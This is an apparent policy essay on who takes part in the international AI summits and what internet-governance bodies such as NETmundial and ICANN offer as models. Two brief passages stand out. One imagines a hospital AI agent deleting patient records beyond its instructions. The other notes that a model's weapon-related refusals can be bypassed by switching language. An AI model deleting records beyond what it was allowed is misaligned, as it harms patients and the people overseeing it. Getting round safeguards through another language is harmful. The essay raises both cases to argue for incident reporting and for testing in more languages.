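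Similarly, an open consultation for the Swiss government that spring did not put catastrophic risk near the top of its priorities. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) proposes six areas for Geneva: open infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI literacy, human rights and humanitarian law, help for smaller states, and secure computing power for regulated industries. Human loss of control over frontier AI is not among them, although participants raised autonomous weapons and compatible safety tests. The organisers had asked what Switzerland was especially good at, which probably steered the answers towards Swiss strengths.

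*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for a narrower core. Its 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio and researchers from Oxford, Tsinghua University, Google DeepMind and the Future of Life Institute, though not all of them support every recommendation. The paper argues that the summits should keep the most capable AI as their main subject because no other forum is dedicated to it. If every country took part, as at the UN, governments would have to accommodate more interests and would risk "watered-down outcomes". A wider agenda could also bring in many more technology companies and draw the summits into disputes over issues such as social media.

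Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a select group loses legitimacy and that critics can call it "a small club of rich countries" that decides for everyone else.

In 2023, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* gave a related reason for the summit's narrow scope. Bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were already working on other harms, and the summit was meant to complement their work without duplicating it. This is more persuasive than a claim that present harms matter less. However, the same document defines AI safety as preventing many kinds of harm, including psychological and economic harm to individuals. The government therefore narrowed the summit to misuse and loss of control because of its priorities, since its definition of safety did not require it.

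Another argument is that officials may be less candid in front of reporters and campaigners from a rival state, because admitting that developers cannot reliably control a new model reveals a weakness in their own country's industry. Computer Weekly reported that the organisers at Bletchley kept the press out of the round tables. Even the Swiss consultation, which was partly an open call, published no comments under people's names.

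The summits only weakly support the idea that smaller meetings help rivals agree. China endorsed the declarations from Bletchley, Paris and Delhi but neither of the main texts from Seoul, the summit with the shortest guest list. The need for candour is also a better reason to close particular sessions than to exclude particular kinds of guest, since a human rights lawyer can keep a discussion confidential as well as a company executive can.

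These arguments combine three kinds of breadth: more subjects, more governments and more outside groups. A trade union can take up speaking time and press for another agenda item. Unlike a government, though, it cannot refuse to endorse a text until others remove a sentence, so it cannot by itself reduce an agreement to only what every government will accept.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer illustrates the difference between a narrow subject and a narrow membership. Velasco and colleagues attribute its success partly to its clear scope. Only about two dozen governments signed it at first, which supports their preference for a small core group. But every UN member state has since joined, so a treaty on a narrow subject need not keep its membership small.

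### The case against a narrow guest list

Critics argue that a small guest list can determine in advance what a summit discusses. The UK government planned to invite people "who have already done thinking in this area", meaning the risks of frontier AI. This is a reasonable way to find experts, but people who think the summit should focus on another area are less likely to qualify. Twelve signatories of the dissenting statement at Bletchley, including the AI Now Institute, objected to "framing a narrow section of the AI industry as the primary experts".

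However, the government chose the summit's subject before it settled the guest list, and it invited some of its critics. The guest list therefore reinforced the focus on catastrophic risk more than it caused it. Publishing a wider list in September 2023 might have changed little unless the new guests could also propose agenda items.

A second objection is that present harms are evidence about future ones. The signatories of the 2023 letter to Rishi Sunak took this view. Abeba Birhane, the Mozilla adviser who dismissed existential risk at a fringe event, supplied some of the best evidence for it. She said companies were racing to build the largest models from the largest datasets, which left little time for audits before release. She also found that larger datasets contained more hateful content, although many had assumed that good and bad material would balance out.

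That finding matters even to people who disagree with Birhane about extinction. A company that skips an audit for racist output because a competitor is about to launch may also cut short a test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. Regulators can learn from a biased recruitment system how a company responds to commercial pressure, but they need specialist tests to learn whether another model could guide someone through making a pathogen.

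Safety rules also need public backing, because delaying a profitable model costs companies money and a government has to defend the delay. In an opinion article for the Deccan Herald after the Delhi summit, Jeni Tennison, the executive director of Connected by Data, wrote that nothing drives distrust and resistance like "the feeling of being out of control". She was writing about the use of AI, but people who have had no say in safety rules may be equally reluctant to support them.

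Some evidence suggests that a wider public would support strict rules. The self-selected voters in the French consultation backed risk thresholds for pausing AI development, which is more than governments agreed to in Paris or Delhi. Opening a summit's preparations to the public therefore does not necessarily remove severe risk from the list of demands.

### Tools that both camps want

Groups concerned with catastrophic risk are also part of civil society. In September 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* proposed a declaration on AI safety and a plan for work after the summit. According to CSIS, many such groups were enthusiastic about the Bletchley summit and extremely disappointed by the Paris one. A host that gave civil society more influence would therefore have heard demands for both more and less attention to frontier risks.

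The two camps also want several of the same measures. The dissenting attendees at Bletchley and the scientists who published a paper a week before the summit both asked for testing and legal liability, and the scientists also wanted compulsory incident reporting. Chairs of the official round tables reported a consensus on the need for proper tests. Tennison, whose main interest is public participation, also wants people to be able to avoid AI systems that could cause "systemic or catastrophic harm".

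A law requiring incident reports could serve both AI ethics and AI safety. Suppose an AI agent in a hospital deletes patients' records while trying to free up storage, and the hospital and the developer have to report what happened. Their reports would help an AI-ethics researcher learn which patients suffered and whether they could get redress, and help a safety researcher learn why the agent went beyond its instructions and whether a more capable version might do something worse.

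Even when the camps agree on tools, they still compete for governments' attention. Testing a handful of frontier models takes a few highly specialised teams with access to the developers' systems. Checking the software that thousands of employers use to sort job applications takes many more inspectors, who need to know employment law. A government with money for only one must choose, even if every group at its summit supports both. The camps therefore disagree less about what the law should contain than about what officials should do first.

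### Four summits compared

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) provide the best count of how the declarations changed, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India essay collection. The table shows their count of references to "AI safety" alongside the number of endorsers and the promises companies made.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
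| Entry for outsiders | By invitation, about 100 people | By invitation, with the shortest list of organisations | By invitation, more than 1,000 people | Open to the public, except on one day |
| Endorsers of the main text | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| References to "AI safety" | 15 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
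| New company promises on severe risk | To let governments test models before release | To publish frameworks with limits on risk | None comparable | None comparable |

Counting references is a crude measure, because the texts differ in length and the Seoul declaration has an annex on safety science. But the companies' promises changed in the same direction. The Seoul commitments were about limits on risk, whereas 13 developers promised in Delhi to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. CSIS observed that in Paris, the companies that had complied with their Seoul promises talked about innovation and showed new products rather than presenting their safety frameworks.

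The Delhi promise on languages is somewhat relevant to severe risk. If a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but answers the same question in another language, people anywhere can get around its safeguards by using that language. Broad participation can bring in people who notice this. However, Singh and colleagues describe the promise as a way to make models more reliable and accessible, with no threshold at which a company would have to stop.

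Tennison's article is the most striking testimony for the narrow summit, because she would be expected to favour the open one after her organisation helped coordinate the 2023 protest letter. In 2026, she called Bletchley "the closest we have come to achieving concrete government commitments" with real requirements for technology companies. She also credited it with bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics. She still considered it exclusive, but thought the few civil society guests had visibly influenced the chair's summary of the discussions.

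Her judgement deserves some weight, but she did not conclude that smaller summits are better. She blamed the later summits' shortcomings on the pursuit of investment, and asked Switzerland to plan early enough for real negotiation between different groups. Bletchley's main promise also worked less well than it sounded, because most of the developers were slow to give the British institute access to their models. Her comparison suggests that a few critics at a round table with company executives can achieve more than hundreds on panels, but not that excluding critics would help.

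### Why four cases cannot settle the matter

Bletchley and Seoul make the fairest comparison because they took place six months apart under the same American administration, with Britain as host or co-host. Seoul's guest list had far fewer academic and civil society bodies, but its texts mentioned safety about as often as Bletchley's, and the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the theme. The company commitments were stronger in Seoul, but officials there could build on the safety policies from Bletchley.

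The later summits differ from the earlier ones in too many ways to isolate the effect of the guest list. France and India both wanted investment, and a large event helped them attract it. CSIS judged that having more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries made consensus in Paris "much more difficult" but helped France win interest in its AI industry. The hosts' economic aims can therefore explain both the higher attendance and the reduced focus on safety, even if attendance had no effect on the agenda.

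India drew investment pledges on a similar scale. During the Delhi summit, the conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani committed $100 billion by 2035 for data centres, according to Singh and colleagues. A government seeking such investment has a reason to talk about opportunity, whether or not it admits rights groups to the summit.

American policy changed as well. France had set up its five working groups by the summer of 2024, so Donald Trump's return to office cannot explain why it chose such a broad agenda, though it can help to explain what happened to the texts afterwards. In Delhi the American delegation strongly opposed any mechanism for the global governance of AI. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.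 Governments made these changes to their institutes at home, and the number of participants at the summits had little bearing on them.

Civil society also had little influence over the later agendas. The French and Indian hosts set the themes themselves, even though India admitted the public. According to Alanoca and Okolo, researchers working on AI ethics and those working on safety both found a place at events outside the main Delhi programme, such as the participatory research symposium PAIRS and AI Safety Connect. Rights groups would probably have gained a better place in the official programme if they had displaced safety groups.

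The word "safety" also seems to have disappeared after outsiders had contributed. India's working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of tools for testing and evaluation. The declaration includes a "Trusted AI Commons", apparently the same project. Nobody has explained the new name, but governments had the final say over the declaration.

There is some evidence that broad participation weakened the summits' focus on catastrophic risk, but it counts more against seeking agreement among 90 governments on frontier AI than against including unions or rights groups. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement partly because the text did not address hard questions about national security, and a narrower meeting might have produced one that Britain could accept. The number of endorsing governments also rose as the texts grew weaker.

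### A small track beside an open one

Velasco and colleagues proposed a two-track compromise before the Paris summit. A core group would work on frontier AI, and a larger group would discuss AI in the public interest.

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and safety of frontier AI | Opportunities to use AI in the public interest |
| Governments | A core group that meets agreed criteria | A wider group, invited by the host or proposed by Track 1's steering committee |
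| Companies | Leading AI developers, perhaps as observers | Not specified |
| Who sets the agenda | The member governments, with expert advice | The host |
| Declarations | The main political effort | Other results possible |

The core group would also choose future hosts from its members two years in advance. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate their agendas, and a small permanent team would keep records from one summit to the next. These changes would also help outside groups, since they would know sooner whom to approach.

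The proposal's weak point is the membership of Track 1. The suggested members are 15 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but no country from Africa or Latin America. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended the Bletchley summit, so Track 1 would be more exclusive than the summit whose focus it is meant to preserve. Kenya is left out even though it belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes.

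The suggested criteria cover AI capabilities, control over developers, expertise and regulation, but not how exposed a country is to harm. If the members discussed when a developer must warn other governments that its model can break into hospital systems, Germany would have a say and Kenya would not, even though Kenya might have fewer people to repair the damage.

Track 1 would include companies but would not guarantee civil society a place. Velasco and colleagues value civil society's views and warn that a steering committee can fail if outside members are "merely token participants", but they would still keep their main political effort in Track 1. Rights groups could speak in Track 2 and still have no influence over the text, which is roughly what they complain about now. The author list includes several people from organisations that work on severe risk and two from Google DeepMind,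 but nobody from a trade union or a human rights organisation.

The proposal also cannot overcome a lack of political will. Any serious talks on frontier AI need the United States and China, and a smaller meeting would not make American officials more willing to accept global rules. It might still let them agree on something modest, such as how to run a test or whom to call after an incident, without having to defend a long declaration at home.

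In *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (July 2026), Velasco, Schuler and colleagues renewed the case for two tracks. They welcomed the growing number of countries taking part but wanted additional technical meetings, so that public engagement would not displace sustained work on frontier AI. These meetings would help because a leaders' summit is too short for experts to settle how to measure a dangerous capability. Between summits, experts could compare test results and report their remaining disagreements.

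Parts of this arrangement already exist. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), where the first proposal's lead authors worked, held a closed discussion on science and safety in Delhi with two Indian partners. Even the Indian government, the most open of the hosts, recognised this small meeting as an official pre-summit event. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the one after it, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*. This resembles the proposed cooperation between successive hosts, but there is still no fixed core group.

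The UN now also offers a broad forum, which strengthens the case for letting the summits specialise. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, brought several thousand people from more than 170 countries to Geneva, according to La Télé. But IISD reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, named safety and red lines among four priorities there. A meeting open to all countries can evidently put severe risk on its agenda, although negotiating limits is much harder.

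A different proposal would make technical safety work available to more countries. Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland start talks on an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, that would audit AI models independently. The institution could give developing countries and small companies access to tests they cannot afford. They also see little appetite for a global watchdog, so an auditing body would probably have to begin with voluntary access. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN until 2025, as its delegate for the summit, but it has not announced plans for such an institution.

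Switzerland's published plans do not mention a separate track for frontier AI. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications lists two priorities, the opportunities of AI and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", and says the framework should leave room for new developments. If the Swiss add a small track, they could reserve a few seats, without a veto, for independent researchers, rights groups and unions. They could also publish the agenda and the conclusions while still letting negotiators speak in confidence.

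The open part of the summit could then check what the small group had promised. Participants in the May workshop wanted a public register of commitments with named owners and deadlines. Partnership on AI has promised in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track past and future summit commitments. The register could cover a company's promise to test its models for dangerous capabilities as readily as a promise on workers' rights, and outside groups could follow both without having attended the small group's meetings.

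## What internet governance offers as a model

Organisers of internet governance meetings have already tried most of the reforms that campaigners want at the AI summits. Over more than twenty years, they have accredited outside groups, let them choose committee members and published drafts for anyone to criticise. An AI summit could copy several of these practices, although some helped companies at least as much as campaigners.

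### Accreditation, advice and shared decisions

The World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, had written rules on who could attend. Organisations with UN consultative status could register, and others could apply for accreditation, which governments approved or refused. Governments could abuse this power, and in 2005 they kept out the campaign group Human Rights in China after the Chinese government objected. But the group at least knew who had refused it and at whose request. The six Korean groups that complained before the Seoul summit had no way to apply, so they had no decision to challenge.

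In 2003 civil society groups also gained their own bureau. It worked with the governments' bureau on practical matters such as speaking time and access to rooms, and left policy to separate caucuses. Officials therefore knew whom to contact, and hundreds of groups did not have to agree on policy first. But the bureau gave the groups no vote, and they were so dissatisfied with the Geneva declaration that they adopted their own.

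In Tunis, governments described internet governance as a task for governments, companies and civil society "in their respective roles", and reserved public policy for states. People have argued about that phrase ever since.

The Tunis summit also led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a UN conference that has met every year since 2006. Anyone can register or propose a workshop. The UN secretary-general appoints an advisory group of about 40 people from governments, companies, civil society and technical bodies to plan the programme. Governments tolerate the forum's openness largely because it has no power to decide anything. A similar group at an AI summit could give outsiders a say over the programme, but not over the declaration.

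Non-state groups have much more power at ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, than at the AI summits. ICANN is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Companies, engineers, users and non-commercial groups develop its policies, and people from these communities choose its directors. Governments have an advisory committee but no vote on the board. If governments agree on a piece of advice, the board can reject it only with 60% of its votes. The board must then look for a compromise, and explain its decision if it finds none.

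### How NETmundial wrote its statement

NETmundial, a two-day meeting in São Paulo in April 2014, is the closest precedent for an AI summit because it had a host government, a deadline and a non-binding text to adopt. Brazil called the meeting after Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence had spied on President Dilma Rousseff. *Extracting lessons from NETmundial* (Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt, 2016), written for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network that took part, is the best account of the meeting's rules. It found that the organisers improvised much of the procedure.

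Two mixed committees controlled the text. The executive committee, which wrote the draft, initially had eight Brazilian members from inside and outside government, nine members from non-governmental groups around the world and one UN official. A high-level committee of 27 reviewed the draft. A Brazilian minister chaired it, and the other members were representatives of 12 governments, two officials from international organisations and 12 people from civil society, business, universities and technical bodies.

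The organisers first invited ideas and received 188 contributions. They then published a draft and gave the public a week to comment on it paragraph by paragraph, which produced 1,370 comments from 280 contributors. In São Paulo, participants discussed the text at four microphones, one each for civil society, business, the academic and technical communities, and governments with international organisations. Everyone, including diplomats, had to queue, and the chairs took speakers from each line in turn and gave them two minutes each.

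After the day's sessions, small drafting groups revised the text on a screen while observers watched. The observers were not supposed to speak, but some drafters consulted them. The high-level committee then made its own changes. At the closing session, two organisers read the whole statement aloud and the participants adopted it by acclamation.

### The fight over "permissionless innovation"

The paragraph on innovation drew the most comments. The draft that NETmundial (2014) published on 14 April said that internet governance "must continue to allow permissionless innovation through an enabling Internet environment".

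NETmundial (2014) counted 116 comments on this paragraph in its consultation report, about one in seven of those on the document's principles. Businesses were the most active group. Many commenters feared that the phrase could legitimise copyright infringement, while others replied that it had nothing to do with copyright. The secretariat saw a consensus emerging that the document should explain the concept more clearly. It had prepared the whole report in 14 hours. It listed the proposed edits to other paragraphs, but summarised the debate on this one in a few lines.

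The argument continued at the microphones, according to the transcript of NETmundial's *Working Session 1* (2014). Robin Gross of the digital rights group IP Justice, speaking for a coalition of civil society groups, supported the sentence as drafted. Jari Arkko, who chaired the Internet Engineering Task Force, a technical standards body, said that permissionless innovation meant creating new applications without having to ask a government, network operator or standards body, and that it did not mean ignoring the law. A speaker from the Motion Picture Association asked for a reference to Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects authors' interests in their work.

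The final text, read out in NETmundial's *Closing Session* (2014), kept "permissionless innovation" but required it to be "consistent with other principles in this document". One of those principles, the right to share information, now had to be "consistent with the rights of authors and creators as established in law". The two additions met much of the film industry's concern without removing the phrase it disliked, but the text did not include the explanation that the secretariat thought commenters wanted.

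Copyright owners have a stronger claim to have influenced this statement than any outside group has for the four AI summit declarations. Ten business commenters and two academics complained that the draft left out creators' rights, and the final text mentioned those rights. One government commenter also asked for intellectual property protection, so the change may not have been due to businesses alone. But anyone can compare the draft, the comments and the final text, which is impossible for the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

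It is unclear who added the two qualifications, or why. In *A Civil Society Perspective on NETmundial Final Outcome* (CircleID, 2014), Gross wrote that civil society lost ground on the most disputed wording at the last minute, in a less transparent part of the process. Gross blamed powerful interests, "generally Hollywood, Government, ICANN", for inserting or weakening text without consensus, but still considered the statement a remarkable achievement, partly because governments and companies had to negotiate the wording with civil society.

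Other late changes are easier to trace. According to Brown and colleagues, the high-level committee deleted some text on mass surveillance at the request of the United States and restored a reference to "respective roles and responsibilities" at Brazil's. Civil society commenters had objected to that phrase because it seemed to put governments first. In the restored version, the roles were to be interpreted flexibly. A participant wrote in Technology Liberation Front's *NETmundial wrap-up* (2014) that nobody announced the sentence in the room where the committee approved the final draft.

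The draft had also been edited privately before it was opened for public comment. Niels ten Oever, who later spoke for dissatisfied civil society groups at the closing session, said in Elektor's *Inside NETmundial* that a leaked earlier version was stronger. Russia also objected that it could not tell how the organisers had chosen which comments to include. India said it had received the revised text only "a little while ago" and needed to consult people at home before accepting its recommendations.

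### The guidelines of 2024 and the twenty-year review

Ten years later, a second São Paulo meeting tried to turn this experience into general rules. It adopted the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines on 30 April 2024, three weeks before the Seoul AI summit. The organisers had received 154 written contributions, and more than 700 people attended in person or online. According to Digital Watch's *Closing plenary*, two people drafted each section, and a committee then worked on the text into the night.

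The NETmundial+10 statement (2024) contains 13 guidelines. Under these, organisers should take account of differences in power, give participants information and resources, respect human rights and linguistic diversity, and have a way of resolving conflicts. The statement then lists practical steps, from defining the issue and finding out whom it affects to preparing a draft. The guidelines are also meant to help people recognise processes that are multistakeholder "only by their name".

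The statement is more specific about negotiations between governments. It says their organisers should publish a timeline showing when outsiders can contribute, document how they evaluated contributions, and record dissenting views. These steps would have answered Russia's complaint from 2014. None of this is binding, and no AI summit host appears to have committed to following the guidelines, although three of the four summits came after their publication.

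In December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed a twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. Governments negotiated the outcome, but they published drafts and invited comments. Commenting on the first full draft that October, the free expression campaign group ARTICLE 19 (2025) urged governments to keep the passages on multistakeholder cooperation, human rights law and gender.

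The adopted document reaffirmed the multistakeholder approach and made the IGF permanent. This fully met a request that NETmundial's participants had made more than eleven years earlier, in 2014, for the forum's mandate to extend beyond five-year terms. The review is also a useful precedent for hosts who think that many governments cannot negotiate a text after publishing a draft, because the General Assembly has 193 members, roughly twice the number of countries that endorsed the Delhi declaration.

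### Rules an AI summit could adopt

After the Delhi summit, the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance published ten recommendations for Geneva and the UN's dialogue on AI. The last was to learn from internet governance. The table pairs each of the other nine with its nearest precedent in that field.

| Recommendation | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|
| Hold regular open consultations on a published timetable | The IGF's consultations on its annual programme |
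| Use existing gatherings, especially in the Global Majority | National and regional IGFs |
| Offer several ways to contribute before, during and after the event | NETmundial's written comments, microphones and remote hubs |
| Let outsiders help shape the agenda and the outcome | The IGF's advisory group; NETmundial's executive committee |
| Publish procedures, submissions and explanations of their effect | NETmundial's public comments, though without explanations |
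| Help participants with visas and travel | NETmundial's travel fund, which came too late |
| Put under-represented groups at the centre of the process | NETmundial's preference for people from under-represented countries |
| Review past commitments | The reviews of the World Summit after ten and twenty years |
| Clarify how the series chooses hosts and coordinates its themes | The IGF's UN mandate |

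Published criteria for invitations would be among the easiest rules for AI summits to adopt. NETmundial let anyone express an interest in attending, and 869 people from 94 countries did so. The organisers then allowed no more than five people per organisation and gave preference to those with experience of the subject and those from under-represented countries. A host with only 100 places could do the same. A rejected charity would then know which criterion it had not met, though a preference for experience tends to favour groups that attended last time.

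A draft that is open to comment needs more time than NETmundial allowed. Of the participants who answered a survey by Brown and colleagues, 87% wanted future organisers to invite comments on a first draft again but allow longer for responses, and 58% would have liked a second comment period on the final document. More time would also suit governments, since officials usually need approval from their capitals before accepting new wording.

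NETmundial took comments but did not reply to them. Suppose that 40 organisations ask an AI summit to require data centres to report their energy use. The host could tell them all at once that several governments would not accept a duty to report, without naming those governments. The organisations would then know that they needed to persuade more governments rather than redraft the clause.

NETmundial's organisers set up a travel fund about three weeks before the meeting and informed applicants so late that many had found other money or given up. Google paid for some civil society participants from developing countries, and APC administered the grants. Using an intermediary is sensible, because neither the host nor a company should choose which of its critics attend. The Swiss government would need to announce any fund months ahead.

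Reserved seats are harder to arrange because someone has to choose who fills them. At NETmundial, a newly formed coalition coordinated the selection of non-governmental committee members, but most survey respondents had taken no part in the process. The choice of civil society co-chair was controversial, mainly because the person chosen had no established record in internet governance. Brown and colleagues recommend that groups choose their representatives publicly, and that drafting teams also include specialists.

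NETmundial had no category for trade unions, so a union delegate would have had to join the civil society line. An AI summit that copied its categories would give workers no separate representation, whereas the International Labour Organization gives them a vote.

### When companies sit beside governments

Gupta's main objection to the Delhi summit was that its structure gave multinational companies "parity with sovereign governments" and normalised a kind of multistakeholder process in which AI companies negotiate rules directly with states. If he is right, more participation by non-state groups could make the problem worse, because companies are non-state groups too.

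A civil society commenter made a similar argument before NETmundial, asking to add "in their respective roles and responsibilities" to the draft's call for everyone to take part. The commenter argued that equal footing would strengthen corporations and let narrow interests obstruct elected governments. Other civil society commenters wanted to delete the same phrase elsewhere in the draft. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics, saw rough parity between states and others as the meeting's achievement and thought critics who dwelt on the late changes had missed the point.

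ICANN's history gives Gupta's worry some support. In 2012 the retailer Amazon applied to run the domain ".amazon". Brazil and Peru objected because Amazon is also the name of the rainforest region they share. ICANN's governmental committee advised against the application, and the board rejected it. Amazon challenged the decision before an independent panel and won in 2017, and ICANN later granted it the domain. Defenders can say that the rules worked, since the company had a right of appeal and used it, but several South American governments still lost the dispute to a company.

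The history of the internet also makes its governance model hard to apply to AI. Engineers, universities and non-profit bodies were running much of the network before most governments took an interest, so governments needed their cooperation. In AI, companies own the leading models and most of the computing power. A summit host that copied internet governance without adjustment could give AI companies the position that engineers and non-profits once held.

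A summit can avoid this by separating the right to comment from the right to decide. Governments would still agree the declaration, but companies, unions and rights groups would all comment publicly on the same draft by the same deadline, so everyone could see what each company had asked for. Gupta described an arrangement with two sides, companies and states. Public comments from all these groups would not make a rights group as powerful as Google, but they would make private requests harder to hide.

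### Money, volume and influence

A related objection is that the best-funded groups will dominate any open process. Civil society wrote 584 of the comments on NETmundial's draft and business wrote 342, so companies did not win simply by writing more. They concentrated on a few points, such as copyright, and had people in São Paulo to argue for those points. Commenters also chose their own sector without any check, so a lobbyist could have posted as an ordinary user.

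Open registration did not produce a balanced meeting either. Governments supplied 38.5% of participants and civil society 18.1%. At the opening ceremony, governments had 26 of the 31 speaking slots. Apart from Brazil, about half of the countries that sent the most people were in North America, western Europe and similar rich regions.

Researchers also compared the vocabulary of the written contributions with that of the final statement. Governments' contributions were the most similar overall, and academics' were the least similar. But the closest document came from the Center for Democracy & Technology, the American group that later published the dissenting statement at Bletchley. Similar vocabulary does not prove influence, because a group may already write the way diplomats do. The result suggests that a well-staffed rights group can produce text that negotiators find usable, which a volunteer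 group in Lagos may struggle to do.

Rules can reduce this advantage without removing it. A host can limit the number of people from each organisation, ask commenters who funds them, and group comments by argument so that 100 copies of one letter count once. Giving each stakeholder group its own microphone also helps, because the chair takes one speaker from each line in turn, even if business has 50 people waiting and civil society has five.

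### Subjects that need secrecy

Some AI subjects resemble arms control, and governments have good reasons not to discuss them openly. Publishing a test of how well a model helps someone make a pathogen could help someone make one. Two rival governments negotiating inspections of each other's data centres may not want observers, and neither will welcome a charity funded by the other.

Governments can keep evidence secret and still publish the draft text. For example, a government could publish a draft clause requiring developers to report certain test results, but keep the results confidential. Campaigners could still point out that the clause sets no deadline or exempts military models.

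Campaigners have also taken part in arms negotiations. When governments negotiated the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in Oslo in 1997, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines attended as an observer and could speak. The treaty was strict, and most countries have joined it. However, the United States, Russia and China never did, and any agreement on the most capable AI models would need at least two of those three. Open participation may therefore suit a declaration better than a detailed verification deal between rivals.

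### Who took part in the UN dialogue in Geneva

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July 2026, used several of these rules. Its website invited written submissions from governments, companies, academics, technical experts and civil society. It has one page for all the submissions and another for their main points. Neither Britain nor India offered both before its summit. The UN also had separate registration for speakers and a page on support for participants.

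Contributors could affect the themes only slightly. The UN said a global consultation was still shaping them, but the proposed themes repeated the numbered topics the General Assembly had already set. Shortly before the event, the home page featured five attendees, all from governments or the UN, with a note that leaders from business, academia and civil society would also attend.

Civil society did get a prominent place on the second day, when Raman Jit Singh Chima of APC (2026) gave a keynote in the governmental part of the programme, at a session on how the various AI dialogues fit together. Chima told the officials that he felt "a bit uneasy" because governments were hurrying to build AI institutions before finishing the work on digital governance. He said that digital cooperation had succeeded when governments, companies, civil society and technical experts worked together, and that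 "a truly blank slate" was rare.

The Global Network Initiative and its partner in Delhi also addressed the dialogue. According to CADE's *Civil society oral input calls for inclusive participation in global AI governance*, they said civil society and the Global Majority had limited representation in AI discussions, and that participants should be able to influence outcomes as well as attend. Two networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement at the dialogue.

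APC's *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026) describes a week in which the dialogue overlapped with the annual forum of the World Summit on the Information Society and the UN's AI for Good summit. The timing helped organisations with several staff in Geneva, since one air fare covered three events, but an organisation with one delegate had to choose between simultaneous sessions.

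There seems to be no public breakdown of the dialogue's participants by type of organisation, so we can't tell whether civil society had a larger share than at NETmundial. The UN describes the dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, which makes it more like the IGF than like a summit with a declaration to sign. Governments could give outsiders plenty of time to speak because there was little text for them to change.

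### What Switzerland has promised for June 2027

On the first day of the dialogue, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said AI governance must put people at its centre and called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The Swiss government has promised consultations, but by August 2026 it did not appear to have committed to publishing a draft declaration or giving reasons for rejecting comments.

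The draft agenda for the Delhi convening, Global Network Initiative's *Reinforcements & Learning* (2026), lists Thomas Schneider of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications on a planned panel on lessons from internet governance. Schneider chaired ICANN's governmental committee from 2014 to 2017, so he has seen how governments work under rules that let them advise but not vote.

There is still enough time for a similar process before the Geneva summit. NETmundial took ten weeks from its first call for contributions to its final statement, and on 5 December 2026 the summit was 28 weeks away. The Swiss government could invite written proposals in January, publish a first draft in early March and allow four weeks for comments. It could answer them in April and leave May and early June for private negotiations between governments. The second UN dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, would let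 outside groups raise objections with many of the same governments a month before the summit.

Switzerland can make these rules only for its own summit, but it could agree with the United Arab Emirates, the next host, on shared rules for 2027 and 2028. A group that missed the first deadline would then know how to prepare for the second.
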